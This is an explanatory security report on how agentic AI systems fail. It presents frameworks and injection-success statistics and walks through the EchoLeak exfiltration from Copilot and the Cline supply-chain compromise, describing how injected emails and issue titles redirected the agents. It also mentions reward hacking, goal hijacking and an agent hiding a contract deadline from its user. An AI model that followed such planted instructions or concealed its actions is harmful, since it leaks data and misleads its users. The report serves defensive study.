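# Cognitive risks of agentic AI in application security

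## What cognitive risk means for software agents

Application security is the work of finding and removing weaknesses that let someone misuse a program. It traditionally protects confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (only the right people can change it) and availability (the service runs when its users need it). Most of the work concerns classic vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code, configuration or design that let someone break a system's security rules. For example, an operating system might give a program a block of memory without first erasing it, which lets the program read whatever the previous one left there. A developer can identify the missing step, add it, and check that the old data is no longer readable.

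Cognitive risk is the risk that an agent's beliefs, inferences, goals or judgement go wrong, through manipulation or the agent's own error, and cause a security failure. A software agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and chooses again. Because no developer wrote the sequence of steps in advance, an agent that acts on a false belief or works toward the wrong goal can break a security rule even when every line of its code works as written.

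### The loop, and where a mistake can enter

An agent that sorts bug reports for a software project, for example, gets its goal from a standing instruction to label each new report by severity, send urgent ones to the engineer on duty, and close duplicates. When a report arrives, the surrounding software assembles the context, which is all the text the model has when it chooses its next action. Here, that text consists of the instruction, the report, earlier tool results, and notes from past runs. The model drafts a plan, such as searching for similar reports before choosing a label. It then makes a tool call, a structured request that ordinary code executes, in this case to search the bug database. The result is added to the context as text, and the model chooses its next action. At the end, the agent may write a note to its memory that later runs will retrieve, for instance that crashes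 in the export feature are usually duplicates of one old report.

Every one of these stages can go wrong.

- The goal may be a poor stand-in for what the developers want. If the agent's instructions stress a short queue, it may close reports that nobody has resolved.
- The context may contain a false claim by the person who filed the report, or a sentence worded as an order, which is the method of indirect prompt injection.
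- The plan may rest on a bad inference from true facts. Two reports show the same error message, the agent closes one as a duplicate, and the closed one described a security hole.
- The tool call may name the wrong project or the wrong record.
- An empty search result may mean that no similar report exists, or that the search failed.
- The note in memory may outlive the conditions that made it true, or an attacker may have planted it (memory poisoning).

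A trust boundary is the point where data or requests pass from a less trusted source into a more trusted part of a system. The sorting agent has one where a stranger's report enters its context. A conventional bug tracker stores the report in a data field and keeps its own instructions in code, but the agent's model receives both the report and its instructions as text. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, ranks instructions by the precedence they should have, with the developer's first, then those of the operator who runs the agent, then the user's, and last those from the environment, meaning web pages, files and tool results. In practice, most agents give text from the environment far more weight than this ranking warrants. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and traces every attack on tool use in a body of 116 papers to it.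 This strong claim rests on one person's coding of the papers, which no second coder checked.

Some trust boundaries lie inside the agent. In Chu's model, the reasoning layer treats its own chain of reasoning as ground truth, so a bad guess at the second step can be used as fact at the fifth, with no outsider involved.

### Manipulation and error

Cognitive risk takes two forms. The first is manipulation, in which someone supplies text, records or false evidence to make the agent decide in their favour. The second is error without an attacker, in which the agent misreads a situation, invents a fact or pursues a measurable substitute for its real goal.

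*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of cognitive risk in a group of agents that responds to security incidents. In the first, an attacker plants a false memory entry that a compromised machine is already isolated, and the agents stop escalating alerts about it. In the second, an agent names a root cause without evidence, stores it, and later treats it as confirmed, without any manipulation by an attacker. In either case, a real intrusion can go unanswered. Defenders can trace a planted entry to its source and close that route, but when an agent invents a root cause, there is no hostile input to filter.

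It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour which branch a failure belongs to. Abuadbba and colleagues describe a compromised log source that hides signs of intrusion and, separately, logs that mislabel real intrusions as false alarms. An agent reading either set of logs would suppress alerts it should raise.

Here, "cognitive" has a functional meaning. An agent's belief is a statement it treats as true when choosing its next actions, and its goal is the outcome it selects actions to achieve. An investigator can often reconstruct both from the record of text and tool calls, without settling whether a language model has a mind. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (Aydin, 2025) likewise compares the behaviour of models and people without claiming that they share a mechanism.

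### How researchers use the word

The term has no standard definition, and the differences affect what gets counted.

Abuadbba and colleagues, who work at Australia's national science agency and the University of New South Wales, use it for one of four dimensions in their 4C framework. Core covers the machinery: runtime, memory stores, tools and permissions. Connection covers communication and trust between agents. Compliance covers law, policy and oversight. Cognition, which they define as "belief and goal integrity", covers the way an agent turns observations into beliefs and beliefs into plans. They list five threats to it:

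- belief drift, in which the agent's picture of the world departs from reality;
- delusional reasoning, a coherent chain of inference that is false;
- reward hacking, in which the agent optimises a proxy such as closed tickets;
- unbounded autonomy, or long plans without effective limits;
- internal goal hijacking, a shift of objective while the agent still appears helpful.

The framework separates Cognition from the rest because an agent can act badly even when its inputs are correct and its tools work. It is conceptual by its own description, and it leaves metrics and tests to future work. Its categories also overlap, since memory poisoning is listed under Core but the description of internal goal hijacking includes subtle edits to memory.

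Three surveys from 2026 draw the boundary of cognitive risk in three other places. Chu divides the agent and its surroundings into seven layers. The second, "Cognitive", covers hijacked plans, reward hacking and stated reasoning that does not match the model's actual computation. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses three tiers of growing autonomy and calls the lowest "Cognitive Autonomy"; harm moves from "thinking wrong" to "acting wrong" once the agent gains tools. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) has four layers and describes the "brain" layer as the agent's cognitive centre.

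| Scheme | Its cognitive part | Place of indirect prompt injection | Place of memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuadbba and colleagues | Cognition | Core | Core |
| Chu | Cognitive layer | Tool execution layer | Memory layer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cognitive Autonomy | Cognitive Autonomy | Cognitive Autonomy |
| Hossain and colleagues | Brain layer | Perception layer | Brain and interaction layers |

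Hossain and colleagues classify attacks by the component where they originate, which for hostile text is the input, while Zhang and colleagues classify such text by what it corrupts, which is the agent's reasoning. Statistics on "cognitive" attacks depend heavily on that choice. Of the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, 56 dealt with the perception layer and 35 with the brain layer, with some counted in both, so moving prompt injection from the perception layer to the brain layer would change the proportions considerably. The definition of cognitive risk given above is based on effect, so it covers both attacks in the table whenever they lead the agent to a wrong decision.

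### Aydin's seven vulnerabilities and 12,180 trials

Aydin, an independent researcher, starts from human psychology and names seven weaknesses:

- authority hallucination: the model invents citations or credentials under pressure to sound expert;
- context poisoning: its stance drifts as slanted information builds up over a conversation;
- goal misalignment loops: it receives conflicting objectives and satisfies none of them;
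- identity confusion: it adopts a role or credential that it does not have;
- source interference: it repeats a false claim from the prompt as fact;
- cognitive-load overflow: it buries the important point under irrelevant material;
- attention hijacking: emotional wording changes its advice on logically identical cases.

Unlike the framework and the surveys, this taxonomy includes measurements. Aydin ran 12,180 trials on seven language models, including GPT-4.1-nano, Mistral-saba-24b, Kimi-k2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model was generally tested under three conditions: a neutral prompt, a prompt built to trigger the weakness, and the same attack preceded by a short guardrail telling the model to think first and verify. Each combination ran 30 times. Testing source interference, for example, took 5 topics × 3 conditions × 30 runs × 7 models, or 3,150 trials. Answers could be up to 500 tokens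 long, or a few hundred words.

Aydin scores the guardrail with a mitigation rate, η = 1 − (failure rate with guardrail ÷ failure rate without it). A value of 1 means the guardrail eliminated the failures, 0 means the failure rate did not change, and a negative value means the guardrail increased it.

The guardrail worked against identity confusion on all seven models, with η at 0.90 or above. It did little against context poisoning on six of them (0.06 to 0.25), though Qwen3-32b reached 0.84. It made source interference worse on six of the seven. Under attack, GPT-4.1-nano adopted the false claim in 56.7% of cases without the guardrail and 78.7% with it, which gives η = 1 − 78.7/56.7 = −0.39. For attention hijacking, η ranged from −0.70 for Mistral to 0.96 for Kimi.

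A companion paper, *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025), reports how often the attacks worked with no guardrail. The median success rate across the models ranged from 22% for identity confusion to 94% for attention hijacking. Each weakness has its own scoring rule, so these rates can't be used to rank the weaknesses. For example, context poisoning had a median success rate of 87%, even though average drift per turn was close to zero. That rate must depend heavily on how little drift counts as a success.

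There are other reasons to treat the numbers with care. In one passage, Aydin reports that Mistral's source interference rose from 30.3% to 71.2%, and in another that it rose from 40% to 88%. Only the first pair yields the published η of −1.35. The companion paper treats −1.35 as the bottom of the range, but the first paper's results table includes −2.71 for Kimi on one of the conflicting-goal tasks. Scoring may also have affected the source-interference result, because the measure counts false claims that the answer repeats, and a model told to check a claim will often restate it, if only to reject it.

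The trials provide limited evidence about agents. They support the claims that text given to a model changes what it asserts, and that a plausible instruction to be careful can fail or backfire. None of the models had tools, worked on a long-running task or changed anything outside the conversation, and Aydin did not test retrieved documents. The risk could be lower or higher for agents. Aydin suggests that the guardrail backfires when it demands verification from a model that cannot verify, so it may work better for an agent that can query a database. But a false statement in a chat answer only reaches the reader, whereas an agent uses it as input to its next action. The rates from these trials are therefore not estimates of how often an agent would do damage.

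### The OWASP list for agents

Practitioners have their own working list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP, a long-established open community for application security, published it in December 2025 and credits more than 100 industry experts, researchers and practitioners with developing it (OWASP, 2025). The list mixes decision failures with ordinary software faults. The last column of the table below separates them, using the mechanisms given for each entry in *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by the list's co-lead (Sotiropoulos, 2026).

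| Entry | What goes wrong | Where the fault mainly lies |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text that the agent reads replaces its objective | Decision |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent puts permitted tools to harmful use | Decision |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits credentials that it should not hold | Software |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a hostile or altered component | Software |
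| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Both |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False records steer later behaviour | Decision |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages | Software |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One false signal spreads through linked agents | Both |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves harm on the agent's confident word | Decision, by a person |
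| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Decision |

The column shows only the main kind of fault, since many real failures need a fault of each kind. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI05, the early open-source agent Auto-GPT makes a bad decision when it obeys text on an attacker's web page and runs a script. The script then reaches the host machine through a misconfigured container, which is a classic vulnerability. The deck's example of a cascading failure also begins with a misjudgement, when one agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack. The system's design then spreads the mistake, because downstream agents accept the alert as authoritative and shut systems down through automated procedures.

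The list records expert judgement and does not measure how common each problem is. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario insist that the risks are not theoretical and give a named example for six of the ten entries. The four without one include insecure communication, cascading failures and misplaced human trust.

### The confused deputy

ASI03 draws on the idea of a confused deputy, which is much older than language models. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

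Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a system directory. Administrators gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so it could record usage statistics. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and a user who learned the billing file's name told the compiler to send debugging output to it. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the output destroyed the billing records.

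Hardy finds no faulty line of code to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the administrators gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one applied to a given file. Checking file names would not have helped for long, because some users had good reason to write to that directory and new sensitive files kept appearing in it. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing records would have no capability for them.

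Agents reproduce this arrangement easily. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant whose powerful access token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover. An outsider then asks that agent to make a private code repository public, and the token lets it comply. Hardy's remedy fits this case well, since the second agent should never have held the token. There is disagreement over how much of cognitive risk the remedy covers, as part of a wider dispute over whether these failures are new. The compiler did not judge the request, and the fault lay entirely in its permissions. The agent that sorts bug reports, however, needs the right to close any report in the queue. If a false claim persuades it to close a genuine warning about a security hole, it is using the authority its developers meant it to have.

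## EchoLeak: an email that redirected an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. To answer questions about an employee's work, it can read whatever that employee can read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could exploit this access to steal data by sending the employee one email. They named the attack EchoLeak, and it became public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international register of known vulnerabilities.

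EchoLeak is a case of indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. It is also a goal hijack, because the attacker's objective replaced the employee's. For the attack to work, Copilot only had to search, read what it found and write an answer.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

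*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of the attack. The attack began with a text email, which could come from any address. The email's instructions read like office guidance for the employee, who did not have to open the email.

The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question, such as how to request leave. Copilot then searched the employee's mailbox, files and chat history and copied related passages into its context. Many such search systems represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers and select the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Ravia did not know whether Copilot's search worked this way, but in Aim's demonstration the email touched on several everyday workplace topics, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various subjects.

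The context now held the employee's question, internal documents and a stranger's email. The email instructed its reader to pick out the most sensitive information available and write it into a web address. Copilot's model did so, and put the address into its answer as the location of an image. Browsers request images automatically when they display a page, so the request would carry the data to the attacker's server. The email also said not to mention it as a source. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study of the attack, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

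The discoverers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee does not have to click on anything the attacker sent. The employee does have to use Copilot, though the published accounts differ slightly on this point. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) reports that Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss described an assistant that scans email in the background. In Ravia's more technical account, the email enters the context only when Copilot retrieves it to answer a question. According to Ravia, the attacker could obtain anything in the context, including earlier chat messages and retrieved documents, but did not have unrestricted access to the company's files.

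### The conventional flaws and the decision to obey

Microsoft had three protections in place, and all three failed. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, checked incoming content for injected instructions but did not flag the email. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every form of link. A browser rule allowed images to load only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request.

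The faults in the filter and the approved list are classic vulnerabilities, which a developer can fix and test. The classifier is harder to fix because it has to judge whether text is an attack. Business email is full of legitimate instructions, and Ravia notes that there are few good collections of real injections for training such classifiers.

Copilot's compliance with the email belongs to a different category, because no line of code made it follow instructions from strangers and adding one would not have stopped it. Reddy and Gujral do find a design fault in the step just before, when the system placed outside text in the same context as internal documents. They class this as a breach of least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. Ravia likewise compares the email to a program with few rights that borrows those of a more powerful one, which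 is another form of the confused deputy.

EchoLeak needed both the conventional flaws and the model's decision to follow the email. The gaps in the filter and the approved list would have been useless to this attacker if the model had ignored the email. With a working filter, the model would still have followed the email, but the secret would have stayed on the employee's screen. Engineers could therefore stop EchoLeak by blocking the route by which the data left, without changing how the model responds to a stranger's instructions.

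### What Microsoft fixed

Aim reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Gruss, Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full repair to May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss called the five months to disclosure very long for a flaw of this kind, and attributed the delay partly to the time needed to find the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about the problem.

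Microsoft described the flaw as "fully mitigated" and listed it as not exploited in its advisory, which the vulnerability database exploitDog reproduces in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, according to the entry in another database, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Aim knew of no affected customers. These statements rest largely on Microsoft's own review, since Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and outsiders cannot inspect its logs.

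The advisory does not describe what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and that administrators reportedly gained an option to exclude outside communications from some of its work. The first change gives attackers fewer ways to extract data and the second gives them fewer ways to insert instructions, but neither gives the model a reliable way to tell whose instructions it should follow.

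The official severity scores also differ. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and the US standards institute NIST rated it 7.5. Both agreed that an attacker could easily exploit it over a network and that it exposed confidential data. They differed mainly on a field called "scope", which records whether a flaw in one component lets an attacker reach resources under another component's control. Only Microsoft marked the scope as changed. The dispute is about whether the trust boundary lay between the assistant and the employee's data or around both.

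Similar weaknesses have since turned up in the same product. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws in Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web reported that one click on a genuine Microsoft link could have given an attacker emails, calendar entries and files. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), describes a Copilot injection flaw that Microsoft patched in August 2026, but the entry's summary is AI-generated, which makes it weaker evidence.

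### Why a model can take data for an instruction

The vulnerability register files EchoLeak under "injection", a family of flaws much older than language models. The best-known member is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by inserting a customer's surname into a command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

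The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. A customer called O'Brien breaks this command, because the database takes the apostrophe for the end of the name and tries to read the remaining letters as SQL. An attacker can put a working command in the same position. A parameterised query prevents this by leaving a placeholder for the name:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

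The program sends the surname separately, as a value. The database fixes the structure of the command before it uses that value, so it can only compare the name with the surnames in its table, whatever the name contains.

A language model has no equivalent placeholder. Software first cuts the whole context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and arranges them in one sequence. The model then calculates a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

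P(next token | developer's instructions, employee's question, documents, email)

Everything to the right of the bar affects the result. Developers can mark where each part begins and train a model to give the marked instructions more weight than the documents. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the extra weight is a learned tendency. These measures make the model's output more likely to respect the boundary between instructions and documents, but they don't enforce it as a fixed rule, the way a database enforces the boundary between command and value.

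The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score a CV. If the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV, the model may act on it. He warns that security staff who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix, and that there may never be one. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Better permissions would have removed the confusion in Hardy's compiler example, but developers can only make a language model's confusion rarer and limit the damage. He suggests that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

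His concern comes partly from the history of SQL injection, which appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases. It took years of breaches before safer defaults made it rare. He expects the same pattern if companies build language models into most of their software before they design against prompt injection. OpenAI took a similar view in the same month, acknowledging that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

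The argument from tokens explains why training alone gives no guarantee, but the failure rate could still fall and has to be measured.

### How often injection works

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test where the agent did what the attacker wanted. It depends on the model, what the attacker knows, which tools the agent has, and how many attempts the test allows.

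The largest early measurement comes from a public contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. These rates are much higher than the success rate per attempt (about 3.4%) because a session could contain many attempts.

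Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and ran them against 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most approached 100% with ten. These attacks had all worked on at least one model before, so the rates apply to an attacker who already has a good collection of proven methods.

A later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), focused on indirect injection and drew 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. An attack generally had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant checking for urgent email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5%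 against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Opus 4.5 still failed in 13 of 37 scenarios.

For most models, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. General ability did not reliably predict resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attackers succeeded 4.8% of the time against Kimi, little more than half their rate against Gemini.

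The contest differed from EchoLeak in ways that could raise or lower the success rates. Participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would rarely know as much. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But attempts counted as successes only if participants submitted them for judging, and participants could not adapt an attack over several turns with the same agent. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, as did researchers from the UK and US government institutes for AI security.

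Developers now publish their own figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The older benchmark result for Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a July 2026 comparison across developers, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's August update.

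| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
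| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, without / with safeguards | 1 | 7.03% / 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark, same benchmark | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
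| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

Only the last four rows before OpenAI's own test share a benchmark. On that benchmark, attackers were ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. Comparisons between other rows are less reliable. Opus 4.8 did worse on coding than Opus 4.6, for example, but the cause could as easily be stronger attacks as a weaker model. The two entries for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.77% and 20.0%, differ because they come from different tests with different numbers of attempts.

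The Decoder also reports that no injections succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios. This is a marked improvement, but the true rate may still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent might meet, this result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% (3 ÷ 129, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). Attackers, however, can keep searching for a scenario that works rather than choosing at random. A company whose agent reads thousands of outside messages a day therefore has reason to limit what a successful injection could do.

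### Limiting what an obeyed instruction can do

The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. A post on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), which has the same title as Ravia's article, applies the term to EchoLeak. Copilot had all three parts, and removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model still follows the attacker's instructions. Willison treats the attack as an extended version of thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen other products, whereas Aim had stressed its novelty.

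Each removal makes the assistant less useful. An office assistant cannot answer questions about the office without private data, or help with correspondence from customers if it never reads outside email. In EchoLeak's case, blocking the route for sending data out does the least harm to usefulness, since employees can do without images from unknown servers in Copilot's answers, but an assistant that books travel or replies to customers has to send information out.

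The trifecta is also a rule about theft, and an injected instruction can do other damage. The assistant that hid the contract deadline did not need to send anything to the attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases by widening the third part. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input;
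- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If the task requires all three, the agent should work under supervision, for instance by asking a person to approve its actions. Supervision takes time and depends on the person noticing a bad action. Two properties can also be enough for harm. For example, a hostile bug report can mislead the agent that sorts the reports even if that agent has no access to private data.

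David C recommends a related principle, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of the person whose information it is processing. The idea came out of a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. Under this principle, Copilot would lose access to internal files as soon as a stranger's email entered its context. This addresses the EchoLeak attack directly, but it also rules out useful work, such as comparing a supplier's email with the company's contract.

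CaMeL keeps more of that work possible by separating the plan from the untrusted data. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the agent's work into three parts:

1. One model sees the user's request, but no untrusted content. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make.
2. A second model reads the untrusted content and extracts the values the program needs, such as a date or an address. It cannot call any tools.
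3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It labels each value with its origin and with who may read it, and checks the labels against security policies before each tool call.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to send a report to the address in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address but cannot add a step to the program. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the notes and the report as confidential, so a policy can block the message or require the employee's approval. These labels are a form of capability, the device Hardy proposed for the compiler in 1988.

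CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot change the program and that private data cannot flow through tool calls in ways the policies forbid. The interpreter enforces this guarantee, so repeated attacks do not weaken it, but it depends on the policies being complete. EchoLeak sent data out when the browser displayed an answer containing an external image. CaMeL would have stopped it only if the developers had treated displaying such an image as a way of sending data.

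Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in settings such as office work, banking and travel. They report that it completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The design suits some requests badly, such as an instruction to do whatever a colleague's email asks, because the first model has to plan without reading the email. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and each request for approval interrupts the user.

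Even with a fixed program, an outsider can supply false information. The guarantee that Debenedetti and colleagues give does not cover attacks that only make the agent misreport what a text contains. If an email falsely claimed that a customer had cancelled an order, the agent would carry out its approved steps of searching, summarising and displaying, and give the employee a false answer. If the employee's request includes a condition, such as paying an invoice once the supplier confirms delivery, a false confirmation can lead the agent to pay for goods that never arrived. The agent would have followed only the employee's instructions, and the payment would break no policy if the company allows that recipient and amount.

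## Cline: an issue title that led to a compromised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run in their editor or from the command line. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line tool. The credential had probably leaked through another agent, which the Cline team used to sort bug reports and which would follow instructions in a report's title. This agent could run commands inside the system that builds the company's software, so one bad decision could affect everyone who installed the product, whereas EchoLeak could expose only what Copilot had in its context. Security staff call this a supply-chain attack, which means reaching users by compromising a component that other software installs or trusts.

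### The sorting agent and its permissions

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can file a bug report, called an issue. On 21 December 2025, they added an automated job that started an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 whenever someone opened an issue. Khan (2026) describes in *Clinejection* how he discovered the weakness in this setup. The job copied the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt and gave the agent tools to edit files, search the web and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

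Khan tested the weakness in a copy of Cline's repository. He wrote an issue title that presented installing a package as a routine step before sorting the issue. The agent wrongly treated the package as necessary for the task and installed it in every attempt, though Khan does not say how many attempts he made. Installing a package can automatically run a script its author supplied, so the agent had no chance to inspect the code first.

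Claude Opus 4.5 was also the most resistant model in the injection contest described earlier. But an attacker needed only one issue title that worked against Cline, and could prepare it in advance on a copy of Cline's setup.

The developers had limited the sorting job's access. It could read the repository and write to issues but could not change the code, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), and it had no access to the secrets used for publishing releases (Willison, 2026). But it shared a cache (files kept to speed up later jobs) with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. Code running in the sorting job could alter those files, and the nightly job would then run them with access to the publishing credentials. Khan found that these credentials could also publish ordinary releases, because the software registries did not separate Cline's test versions from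 its production ones.

### From the warning to the release

Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026. He followed up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, received no substantive reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes.

Someone else had apparently used the method already. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened it on 28 January, with a title much like those Khan had tested. Khan confirmed that his test copy had been public, and Bargury infers that the attacker found the method there. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed several times in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of cache tampering.

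On 10 February, an anonymous sender told Khan that they had working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan forwarded the message, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every exposed credential. But its staff had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes the command-line tool. They had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

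At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used this token to publish version 2.3.0. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which reproduces Cline's security advisory, gives the same time and describes the same change to the package. Cline released a clean version at 19:23 UTC and deprecated the unauthorised one a few minutes later, so the exposure lasted about eight hours.

Version 2.3.0 contained the same Cline program as the previous release, plus an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Rizwan considers OpenClaw harmless and states that nobody gained access to user data. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, describes OpenClaw as dangerous to install without consent because it runs in the background with broad access to files and commands. Neither source reports that anyone used OpenClaw to enter an affected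 machine.

The number of installations is unknown. Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0, which can include automated downloads and repeated downloads by the same user. Rizwan gives no count. The editor extensions, which account for most of the potential reach Khan warned about, were unaffected. Cline had successfully replaced their publishing tokens on 9 February, and its audit of releases since 21 December found no other unauthorised version.

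### Where the chain could have broken

Cline's records establish that the agent had excessive access and that someone later used a stolen token. The account of what happened in between relies more on inference.

| Link | Kind of failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent and put text in its prompt | Excessive permission | Established by the job's settings |
| The agent obeyed a title and installed a package | Decision by the agent | Shown in Khan's tests, inferred for the real attack |
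| The agent could run shell commands | Excessive permission | Established by the job's settings |
| The nightly job reused files that the sorting job could alter | Conventional build-system weakness | Weakness established, its use inferred from failed runs |
| Credentials for test versions could publish ordinary releases | Excessive permission | Established by Khan and confirmed by the release |
| Cline left the exposed npm token active | Conventional weakness in handling credentials | Established by Cline's admission |

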